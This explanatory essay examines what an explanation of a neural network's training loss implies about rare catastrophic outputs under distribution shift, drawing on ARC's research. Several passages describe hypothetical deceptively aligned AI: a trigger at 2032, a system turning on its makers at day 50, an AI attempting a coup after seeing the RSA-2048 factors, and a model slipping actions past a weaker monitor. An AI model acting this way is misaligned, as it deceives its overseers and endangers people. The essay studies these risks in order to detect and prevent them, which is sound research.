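# What an explanation of a neural network's training loss says about rare outputs on other inputs

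## What is an explanation of training loss, and why ask it about other inputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training runs the network on many example inputs and gradually changes the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the task requires. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained mostly on next-token prediction, in which the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The loss is high when the network gave little probability to the fragment that followed. Engineers can measure a trained network's average loss very precisely, but they generally cannot derive it from the parameters. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of making AI systems safe to this gap,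 because people who do not know why a network works cannot tell which changes in its inputs would make it stop working.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants to explain why a network gets low loss in a formal language that a computer program can process, and then use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. The catastrophes that worry ARC are so rare among training inputs that ordinary tests would not find one, but they may be common among the inputs the network receives later. Researchers therefore have to use an explanation built from one set of inputs to make estimates about another, and nobody yet knows in general when this is possible.

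### Loss, inputs and catastrophes

The same network can have a low average loss on one set of inputs and a high one on another, so a statement about loss needs to specify the input distribution, which is the probability distribution the inputs are drawn from. We call the training distribution D, the network M, and its output on an input x M(x). The training loss is the average loss of M over inputs x drawn from D. We use D′ for any other input distribution, such as the requests users will send in a few years.

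ARC's 2024 post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an imaginary engineering assistant that receives a project description x and returns a suggested action M(x). The post reserves the word "catastrophic" for the few bad suggestions that must never occur, such as the plans for a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector C is a function that marks each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The quantity of interest is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D.

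ARC assumes that C catches catastrophes with reasonable reliability, that a useful network which never triggers C is possible, and that running C on every output after training would take too much computation. (If C took little computation, one could use it as a filter.) These assumptions are generous, and ARC admits in the post that it does not know how to build a detector that satisfies the first two. By default, ARC pictures C as a weaker, trusted AI system that gets far more time to examine an action than the stronger system had to propose it, but a sufficiently clever M might still get an action past such a checker. Even with a perfect detector, a hard problem remains. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, describes this remaining problem as purely formal: given a distribution, a network and a well-defined event, calculate the probability of the event.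 He calls the problem low probability estimation when that probability is too small to measure by running the network on random inputs.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose the probability of catastrophe on D is p, and testers run the network on n independent inputs from D. The chance that they see no catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. With a billion inputs and p equal to one in a trillion, np is 0.001, so the testers see no catastrophe 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if p is zero. Seeing no catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about which of the two networks they have.

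A clean result does rule out large values of p. If p were 3/n, a clean result would have a probability of only about 5%, so after a billion clean runs it is reasonable to believe that p is below roughly three in a billion. The runs don't rule out smaller values, and lowering this bound by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many runs. Developers can also use adversarial training, in which a "red team" deliberately searches for inputs that make the network misbehave, and the developers train the network on whatever the team finds. But if the team finds no catastrophic inputs, the developers learn only that such inputs are hard for that team to find.

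Even an event with a probability of one in a trillion can matter, partly because a network may answer a very large number of requests. A network that fails once in ten billion requests will fail about a hundred times in a trillion, yet a billion test runs would most likely have shown no failure at all. Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities, though, is that they can rise enormously when the input distribution changes.

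### The 2032 trigger

Hilton gives the example of a network that infers the current year on every input, which it can do from incidental evidence such as the dates on news articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want when it infers a year before 2032, but does something completely different when it infers 2032. Researchers call a network deceptively aligned when it pursues some harmful end and behaves well in training because it is in training. A hidden condition like the one in Hilton's example is the simplest model of how such a network could look from the outside.

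This network has excellent loss on the training distribution D, where the condition almost never holds because the text comes from the past. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one training input in a trillion contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. The probability of catastrophe on D is then one in a trillion. When 2032 arrives, almost every input contains such evidence, so the probability on that new distribution is close to one, even though the network's parameters haven't changed.

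Testers might try to provoke the failure by altering the dates on old articles. Hilton doubts that this would work against a capable system, because it could detect other details in the articles that don't fit the new dates. He also describes a version of the problem where testing fails for mathematical reasons. A cryptographic hash function is quick to compute but very hard to run backwards. If the trigger is "the input hashes to a long string of zeros", the network can easily check for it, but a tester may have no practical way to produce an input that passes.

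The condition must be encoded somewhere in the parameters, so ARC looks inside the network. Hilton describes how an estimate could stand in for the missing input. The testers do not know which details would make a forged 2032 article convincing, so they randomize the president's name and any other details they think might matter. Nearly all the resulting articles are unconvincing. But suppose the network contains, say, three neurons that each detect one detail, and the catastrophic behaviour follows when all three fire together. An algorithm that uses this structure can then assign the behaviour a small positive probability, even if nobody has found an article that triggers it. Developers can train the network to lower that probability. The testers still have to think of a distribution that gives the trigger at least a slight chance of appearing. When an audience member pressed Hilton on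 this, he replied, correctly, that any form of adversarial training has the same difficulty, but this does not resolve it.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

The kind of reasoning that such an algorithm would use appears in miniature in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that someone examines C and finds that it outputs 1 only when three separate conditions all hold of the network's output. Suppose that they also find, from the structure of M and D, that the three conditions are independent of one another. Each holds for one input in a million. The probability that all three hold is then

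10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in all, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. The saving comes entirely from knowing how the conditions combine, and the risk is being wrong about that. For example, if the three conditions always held on the same inputs, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

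The conditions in this example are known to be independent, but often nobody knows whether they are, and the estimate has to start from a default assumption. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose treating two quantities as independent until someone points out a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by two, and infinitely many in total. No one has proved that there are infinitely many, but the estimate is good. The known corrections raise it by about 30% (one is that if x is odd, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime). The same default gives just as many pairs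 for x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Until someone notices this, the method assigns probability 1 to the false conclusion that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that probabilities reached this way do not include the chance of having overlooked something.

ARC wants to turn this practice into a formal system. An estimator, written G, takes a quantity X and a heuristic explanation π and returns G(X | π), its best estimate of X given π. It always returns a number, unlike a proof checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. The explanation describes structure, such as "C is the conjunction of these three conditions". A further argument can move the estimate in either direction, even away from the truth, as when someone points out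 only one of two errors that had been cancelling. People need not be able to follow π, and ARC expects that for a real network it could be as large and as opaque as the network itself. Most interpretability research instead looks for partial descriptions that people can understand.

ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, meaning that it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The term has no agreed formal definition, but *Competing with sampling* illustrates it with a function that takes n-bit inputs and returns 0 or 1. The estimator's explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than zero. The estimator then evaluates the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects the hundred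 checked inputs to the rest, whose estimated average stays at zero. This seems unreasonable if the function returns 1 everywhere, but ARC answers that such a function must have a short explanation, which someone should then supply. The 2032 network calls for an estimate that doesn't extrapolate in this way, because its good behaviour on a hundred inputs, or a billion, has no bearing on the inputs that contain the trigger.

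### Why explain the loss?

ARC chose to explain a network's performance in training. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of very small networks as test cases, equates an explanation of a network optimized for a particular loss with a mechanistic estimate of that loss.

The smallest network in the post has 10 parameters and has to indicate which of two numbers is the second-largest, meaning the smaller. Its answer depends on the sign of a function that is linear on each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. On four of them, the parameters guarantee the right sign. On the other two, which contain the line where the numbers are equal, two coefficients that should match differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the line and is wrong in the thin sliver between. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which favours no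 direction in the plane, the sliver has probability 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about one in 13,000. This agrees closely with the measured error rate, and calculating it took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. (Here the post estimates accuracy instead of the closely related loss.) The error rate depends on the input distribution as well as the network, and if every input fell inside the sliver, the same network would always be wrong.

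Explaining the training loss is also a practical choice. Training lowers the loss step by step, and most of the computation that goes into a language model goes toward lowering its loss on next-token prediction. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network, using a second process that records the structure each parameter change adds. *Competing with sampling* suggests that this process might take about as much computation as the training itself, roughly doubling the total. Explaining the network only after training could be much harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC staff member, notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could in principle be true of a network's parameters. An explanation built during training has to explain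 something already present then, as the loss is. ARC also hopes the explanation will be general enough to answer questions that nobody asked during training, including questions about C.

The trigger shows why one might hope so. Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, discussed a similar case in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A system checks each day whether day 50 has come and turns on its makers if it has, but its training stops at day 40. Anyone explaining why this system behaves well in training has to account for the check, and the only available account is that day 50 never comes during training. So the explanation of its good behaviour, unlike a table of test results, includes the exact condition under which that behaviour ends.

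### A short history

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. His 2022 paper with Neyman and Xu began the line of work described here. It credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the presumption of independence in essentially the same form ten years earlier. The paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that estimates add up as averages do and that irrelevant arguments don't change them, and reports that no known estimator has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The post on tail risk applied the programme to rare catastrophes the same year. In 2025 ARC reorganized its research around the more concrete target of estimating a network's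 average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. He describes the plan as resting on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than a 50% chance. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant. One network in the *AlgZoo* collection has 432 parameters and was trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC studied it at length without producing an adequate estimate of its accuracy. Christiano writes that explaining the networks in the collection would still be a huge milestone.

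### One question in two parts

Suppose the work succeeds anyway, and we have an explanation π that fully accounts for a network's low loss on D. Does π determine how probable a catastrophe is on inputs from D? Does it also determine this for inputs from D′? ARC warns in its post on tail risk that estimates for a fixed distribution "might be highly uninformative" about what a system will do in practice, so we cannot assume that a good answer for D also holds for D′.

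The three conditions from earlier show how the answers can differ. Suppose they are three checks inside the 2032 network, and stray details in the training text satisfy each one once in a million inputs, independently of the others. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for all three succeeding together is then right on D, but in 2032 they succeed together on nearly every input. An explanation consisting only of the three rates and their independence is accurate on D and useless in 2032. If it also includes what the network does when all three checks succeed, it is still useful, provided that someone can describe the new inputs well enough to work out how often that happens.

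## What does low training loss, fully accounted for, imply about rare outputs elsewhere?

The simplest way to use an explanation of the training loss is to keep only the number it gives, which is the network's average loss on D, correct to within some margin. We can then use elementary probability theory to work out what this number implies about catastrophes on D and on D′. The values in the examples are invented.

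### The loss that remains unexplained

Researchers usually measure a language model's loss in nats. If the model gave probability r to the text fragment that came next, the loss is −ln r, so a loss of 10 nats means a probability of about one in 22,000.

Suppose that an explanation which assumes no catastrophes accounts for the average loss to within 0.001 nats, and that each catastrophic output adds 10 nats to the loss on its input. If catastrophes have probability p on D, they add 10p to the average. This stays inside the margin as long as

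10p ≤ 0.001, or p ≤ 10⁻⁴.

An almost perfect account of the loss is therefore compatible with one catastrophe in every ten thousand inputs, or a hundred million in a trillion. This limit assumes the explanation is exact about everything else. If it overestimates the ordinary part of the loss by 0.01 nats, that error can offset the error from catastrophes, and the catastrophe rate p can be eleven times as large.

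A smaller margin lowers the limit, but checking it takes many more inputs. To lower the limit to one in a trillion, the account has to be right to within 10⁻¹¹ nats. If the loss varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1 nat, measuring the average that precisely takes about 10²² inputs, whereas counting catastrophes directly would take around 10¹². ARC points out in its post on tail risk that training for good average performance can leave the probability of such rare events almost uncontrolled.

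The units also matter, because developers normally report a language model's loss per fragment. Over a document of 1,000 fragments, a margin of 0.001 nats per fragment adds up to 1 nat, so a tenth of documents could each have 10 nats of extra loss without exceeding the margin.

Assuming that a catastrophe adds 10 nats to the loss is also generous, because next-token loss depends on the probability the network gave to the text that followed, not on what the network would have written. Suppose we alter a network so that at each step it writes a catastrophic fragment with probability ε and otherwise behaves as before. The probability of every ordinary fragment is multiplied by 1 − ε, so the loss on ordinary text rises by −ln(1 − ε), or about ε. A margin of 0.001 nats therefore allows a catastrophic fragment once in a thousand steps, and a network with that defect would produce at least one in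 63% of its thousand-fragment answers.

If the loss does not penalize the catastrophic output, a low loss implies nothing about how often that output occurs. For example, training text may include working instructions for a weapon, and predicting them well lowers the network's loss. People who rate an engineering assistant's suggestions may also give full marks to a plan for a doomsday device because they fail to recognize it. The loss is an uncertain guide even to behaviour that developers want. Block, Ash and colleagues warn that cross-entropy, the standard next-token loss, can predict a model's later performance poorly. They propose using coverage instead, which is the amount of probability that the model places on high-quality responses.

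### Three limits on what a shift can do

Even if someone knows p exactly, they may not know how large the probability can become on D′. This problem also motivates Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024).

Let A be the set of inputs on which the network's output is catastrophic. (If the network makes random choices, count them as part of the input.) Then p is the probability of A under D, and we write q for its probability under D′. The likelihood ratio L(x) = D′(x)/D(x) is the number of times as likely an input x is under D′ as under D. If this ratio never exceeds K, each input in A contributes at most K times as much to q as it does to p, so

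q ≤ Kp.

With p = 10⁻⁴ and K = 1,000, q can be as large as 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if D′ makes every catastrophic input a thousand times as likely and scales down all the others to compensate. So no argument from p and K alone could give a tighter limit.

The single most exaggerated input determines K, even if that input hardly ever occurs. The chi-square divergence, written χ²(D′‖D), is less sensitive to it, because it is an average: the mean of L² over inputs from D, minus 1. Now q is the mean over D of a product, namely L multiplied by a function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares. This gives

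q ≤ √((1 + χ²)p).

Both limits are cases of one inequality, which *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves for the Rényi divergences. These measure how far apart two distributions are, and each has a number called its order. Infinite order gives the likelihood-ratio bound, and order 2 gives the chi-square bound because χ² = exp(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses this identity in the same way.

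The measure most familiar in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(D′‖D), which is the mean of ln L(x) over inputs from D′. It is also the extra loss, in nats, that someone would suffer by predicting inputs from D′ with the probabilities that are right for D. To get a bound from it, suppose that an observer records only whether each input lies in A. Throwing away the other details cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the full divergence is at least as large as the divergence between two biased coins:

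KL(D′‖D) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Expanding the logarithms gives q ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging,

q ≤ (KL(D′‖D) + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) goes through these steps, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives the same bound and several variants.

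| What one knows about the shift | Limit on q | With p = 10⁻⁴ | With p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio K at most 1,000 | Kp | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 + χ² equal to 1,000 | √((1 + χ²)p) | 0.32 | 0.00003 |
| KL divergence of 3 nats | (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The KL bound improves very slowly as p falls, because it depends on p only through p's logarithm. Making a catastrophe a hundred million times rarer on D lowers the limit on q only from 0.40 to 0.13. After a shift of 3 nats, the bound guarantees that q is below one in a million only if p is smaller than 1 divided by a number with 1.6 million digits.

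Replacing the entropy with ln 2 in the derivation is crude, but it loosens the bound only slightly, as an example shows. If p = 10⁻¹² and we replace the input drawn from D with a catastrophic one in 12% of cases, chosen in proportion to the probabilities under D, then q is 0.12 and the new distribution has a KL divergence of about 3 nats from D. The catastrophic inputs have become over a hundred billion times as likely, but the divergence is an average of log ratios, which can stay small while a few ratios are enormous.

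### Long documents

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 or a divergence of 3 nats would be modest for inputs the length of a document. Suppose, for simplicity, that a document consists of n independent fragments and that the shift affects each in the same way. The largest likelihood ratio for the document is then the largest ratio for one fragment raised to the power n, and the KL divergence is multiplied by n. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026), a paper on learning from a sequence of choices, sets out that 1 + χ² is also raised to the power n.

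A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, where the shift is between two models' outputs. Even if the ratio of the models' probabilities is at most 2 for each fragment, an event can become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely over 100 fragments.

Much smaller shifts have the same effect on longer texts. If p is one in a trillion and the largest ratio for each fragment is only 1.01, Kp exceeds 1 after about 2,800 fragments, a few pages of text, and no longer limits the probability. The chi-square bound stops limiting it at the same length if χ² is 0.01 per fragment, and the KL bound does so after about 2,700 fragments if the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per fragment.

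Although the fragments of real text are not independent, the KL divergence for a document is still the sum, over positions, of the average divergence at each position given the text before it. A single piece of news can add a lot to this sum. If every article in 2032 names a president whose name D would put in one article in a million, this fact alone contributes about 14 nats, which is about half of the 27 nats at which the KL bound for p = 10⁻¹² becomes uninformative.

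An empty bound is not evidence of danger. Most differences between articles from 2020 and articles from 2032 presumably don't affect whether a given network fails, so q might be as small as p. But p and a measure of the overall shift aren't enough to identify which differences are harmless, because neither contains information about what triggers the failure.

### Inputs that the training distribution never produces

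If some input has probability zero under D and a positive probability under D′, the likelihood ratio at that input is infinite, and so are both divergences. All three bounds then allow any value of q. This is called the support problem, because a distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce.

Changing what the network does on inputs outside the support of D leaves both its loss on D and p unchanged, so a better inequality would not solve the problem. Two networks with the same loss and the same p could differ completely on those inputs, with one behaving well on all of them and the other catastrophically on every one. If D′ places 5% of its probability there, those inputs could contribute anything from 0 to 0.05 to q. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) base a broader argument about language models on a similar observation, that models can have equal test loss because the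 KL divergence between them is zero or nearly zero, yet still behave in markedly different ways.

How often the problem arises depends partly on what D means. If D is the finite list of training documents, almost every new document lies outside its support. If D is the wider process that produced those documents, far fewer do, but nobody can write D down.

ARC suggests adding noise to the training distribution to reach more of the possible catastrophes. With enough noise every input becomes possible, though ARC concedes that the catastrophic inputs found this way may be very unrealistic. Noise also makes the infinite likelihood ratio in the bounds finite, but still too large for the bounds to be useful. Suppose there are 50,000 possible fragments and half of all training inputs are sequences of 1,000 fragments chosen at random. Any particular document of that length then has a probability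 of at least about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰, so a document that becomes common under D′ could still have a likelihood ratio with thousands of digits.

An input can also be possible in principle but practically never occur. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, one of a series of critical posts he wrote after leaving ARC, recalls an example of Christiano's. An AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has yet factorized, and then attempts a coup. The system can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so false ones would not trigger the coup. A randomly chosen number of the right size has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors. Once somebody publishes the factors, the probability that an input contains them is no longer negligible. Matolcsi argues that any distribution built beforehand will give the true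 factors an astronomically small probability, so even a correct estimate of the risk would be indistinguishable from noise. He says ARC accepts that this is a problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution.

### Knowing what the catastrophe depends on

The bounds become useful again when we know which part of the input matters. *Few Batches or Little Memory* uses this for its own problem. If an event depends on at most n observations from a much longer stream, only those n observations contribute factors of 1 + χ².

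The same reasoning applies inside a network. Suppose that the output is catastrophic exactly when one internal check succeeds, and that the check succeeds on one input in a trillion from D. If we can show that it succeeds at most a thousand times as often on D′, then q is at most one in a billion. Other differences between D and D′, such as the length of the documents, don't affect this bound. D′ can even include inputs outside the support of D, as long as the description of the check holds for them too. But the output's dependence on a single check is a fact about the network's structure, and no value of the average loss implies it. Any confidence that carries over from D to D′ has to come from structural facts like this one.

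ARC's current plan requires such facts. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: finding explanations*, ARC describes the goal as a single explanation of the network's learned structure.

The ten-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers is simple enough to compare knowing only its overall error rate with also knowing where it errs. On Gaussian inputs it errs about once in 13,000, always in a thin sliver of directions beside the line where the numbers are equal. Restricting the inputs to directions within one degree of that line leaves 4 of the 360 degrees, counting both ends. The largest likelihood ratio between the new and original distributions is then 90, so the error rate on the new inputs can be at most about one in 144. Restricting the inputs to 4 degrees well away from the line gives the same ratio and limit. Someone who also knows where the sliver lies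 can calculate that the error rate is about one in 144 near the line and zero well away from it.

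## Why can a fixed explanation stop giving usable estimates when the inputs shift?

An explanation of a large network would contain many structural facts, like the position of the sliver in the ten-parameter network, but also many facts that are true only on the training distribution D, such as how often some internal feature is active, which features vary independently, and which parts of the network contribute too little to mention. An explanation is fixed if it builds in such facts and can't take a different distribution as input. Its estimates for D′ can then be badly wrong even if every fact in it was correct on D.

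### Rates that go out of date

ARC illustrates its approach to rare catastrophes with a detector C that represents each suggested action as a point in an abstract space. C marks the action as catastrophic only if the point lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose researchers look inside the network M and find, for each direction, a feature that pushes actions that way. (A feature here is a pattern in the network's internal activity.) If each feature is active on one input in a hundred and the features are independent, the estimated probability that all 20 are active is

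(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Now suppose the engineering assistant gets new customers, whose projects activate each feature half the time. The features are still independent, so the probability is now (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The explanation was right about how C works and about the independence, but its estimate is too low by a factor of about 10³⁴. Each rate is too low by a factor of 50, which might be tolerable for a single rare feature. But the estimate is so small because it multiplies 20 rates together, and this also makes it very sensitive to a shift in the inputs. Even if every rate had only doubled, the product would have risen about a millionfold.

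### Features that stop being independent

The calculation also relies on the features being independent, which depends on the inputs as well as the network. The table gives the probability, under different assumptions, that all 20 features are active.

| How often each feature is active | How the features are related | Probability that all 20 are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | Independent | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
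| 1/2 | Independent | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/100 | Always active together | 1/100 |
| 1/2 | Always active together | 1/2 |

If the features start being active together, the probability can rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1/100 without any change in how often each one is active. A team that monitored the 20 rates separately would see nothing unusual. If the rates rose to 1/2 and a team put them into the old formula, it would get about one in a million, when the true probability could be 1/2, over 500,000 times as high.

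The estimate can also fail when the features are far from perfectly correlated. Suppose that one request in a million comes from a weapons programme, and that each feature is active on 90% of those requests, independently of the others. All 20 are then active on about 12% of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so the overall probability of a catastrophe is about one in eight million. The other requests are unchanged, and each feature's overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.00009%. A test on ten thousand inputs has a 99% chance of including no request from the weapons programme, in which case the features would look independent.

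This mistake is easy to make under the presumption of independence, because the connection between the features depends on who sends the requests. If the weapons programme sent no requests during training, the features had no connection on D for anyone to point out.

### Parts that looked negligible

An explanation normally leaves something out, and the obvious candidates are parts of the network that hardly ever do anything. One common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a unit that computes ReLU(x − 6), where x has a standard Gaussian distribution on D, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit is active only when x exceeds 6, which happens about once in a billion inputs, and its mean output is

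φ(6) − 6 × P(x > 6) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where φ is the Gaussian density. If x has mean 6 on D′ and the same standard deviation, the unit is active on half of all inputs. Its mean output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

Suppose the explanation replaces this unit with zero. Its mean squared error is then about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ on D and 0.5 on D′. Someone who checks only the average error on D has no reason to keep the unit. The check for the year 2032 is also dormant on D. If it returns "yes" on one training input in a trillion, an explanation that replaces it with a constant "no" is right about every other input from D and wrong about nearly every input in 2032.

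An omission is harder to repair than an out-of-date number. If the explanation contains the formula ReLU(x − 6) along with its old mean, anyone who learns the new distribution of x can recalculate the mean. An explanation that omits the unit can't be corrected this way, even with full knowledge of D′, so someone has to go back to the network to find the unit.

### What the fitting process rewards

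Researchers fit most of such an explanation with an optimization procedure, which adjusts it until some average error is small. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simpler network that learns a large set of features and reconstructs the original network's internal activity from the few that are active on each input. Training an SAE minimizes its average reconstruction error over a sample of inputs. ARC points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the sample is unlikely to contain any, and the SAE may not learn the features that matter for them.

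ARC therefore designed a variant that does not need a sample. It starts with a mathematical description of the features in one layer and finds features for the next layer by minimizing a KL divergence. This divergence is between the next layer's activity as implied by the first description and that activity as described by the new features. ARC can calculate a bound on the divergence directly, so even an event too rare to appear in any sample has some effect on the result.

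The effect is tiny, though, because a KL divergence is an average. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might be highly informative about whether an action is catastrophic but almost useless for describing typical inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature is active on one input in a trillion and that including it improves the description of those inputs by 20 nats. Including it then lowers the average divergence by 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. A feature that improves the description of one input in ten by only 0.01 nats lowers the average by 0.001 nats, which is fifty million times as much. If there is room for only one feature, minimizing the divergence will leave out lethality.

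ARC would like to replace the KL divergence with an objective that is more sensitive to differences affecting the probability of catastrophe, and it considers how to define that objective exactly a major open question. Giving more weight to all rare inputs is not enough, because inputs can be rare in countless ways, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophe. The objective presumably has to use information about C to favour the rare inputs that are relevant to catastrophe.

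### A wrong estimate and no estimate

Putting new rates into the old independence formula gives a wrong estimate for D′. But if the explanation is only that the probability of a catastrophe on inputs from D is 10⁻⁴⁰, it gives no estimate for D′ at all, because it contains no formula that could take the new rates.

This can be hard to notice because ARC's estimator G always returns a number. For D′, it might return 10⁻⁴⁰ again, or a default value it uses when given no argument. Neither number contains information about D′. A developer who receives one gets no warning that a real estimate is missing, and so may not collect more information or hold the system back. It would help if an explanation recorded which of its facts depend on D.

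The experiments so far mainly concern wrong estimates. Their explanations are simplified networks or parts of networks, which researchers can run on any input to compare the output with the original network's.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In an early test, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a transformer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this by attention, which compares a vector for the current position with vectors for other positions. Each transformer had two layers, and the experiment concerned the attention in the second.

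The researchers collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, calculated the directions in which they varied most, and discarded the rest. They then tested the simplified network on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. With only four directions left, it made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Both did worse when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The original got about 75% of these predictions right, and a version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. Anyone using the simplified network to explain the original would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

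The remaining directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the simplification lost the rest. The strings used for it may not have included the relevant variation, in which case a wider range of strings would help. Or the network may represent an important feature only weakly, perhaps because the feature was rare in training or hard to compute. A method that keeps the largest sources of variation can then discard the feature even if the data include it, and a lethality feature could easily be this weakly represented.

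A similar test used four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the gap was especially large for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one particular attention component reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce agreement.

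Friedman and colleagues mention a parallel in neuroscience. Researchers once studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Later experiments with natural scenes revealed cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with bars and grids could not have established what those cells do.

### Newer tests on language models

Researchers have since found similar failures in larger models, though these are still much smaller than the leading ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) examines circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers select because they reproduce the network's behaviour on some task. In the paper's main tests, a circuit contains 5% of the connections between the network's components. A circuit scores 1 if it favours the right answer over a wrong one as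 strongly as the full network does, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

One study created 32 variants of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on related variants of the same task. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. Allowing for noise in the scores, each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

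In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit found in the model Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Most people would call these the same task, and the shift between them is far smaller than the shift from 2020 to 2032. But the circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, so how well an explanation transfers depends a lot on the behaviour.

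A high score also doesn't show how many mechanisms a circuit combines. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box questions in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Including more kinds of input in the search therefore helps with those kinds, but a good score on the mixture is no evidence about any kind the researchers forgot to include.

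Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain this failure geometrically for SAEs and similar tools. Let h be the vector of activity in some layer. The mean of the matrix hhᵀ over all inputs measures the activity in each direction, and an SAE trained on D mainly learns the r directions with the most. When the inputs shift, these leading directions can rotate while the SAE's features stay fixed. Lim and colleagues prove that the distance between the old and new sets of leading directions is at most 2/γ times the size of the change in this mean matrix. Here γ is the difference in activity, on D, between the weakest direction in the set and the strongest one outside it. If these two are nearly equal, even a small shift may swap them.

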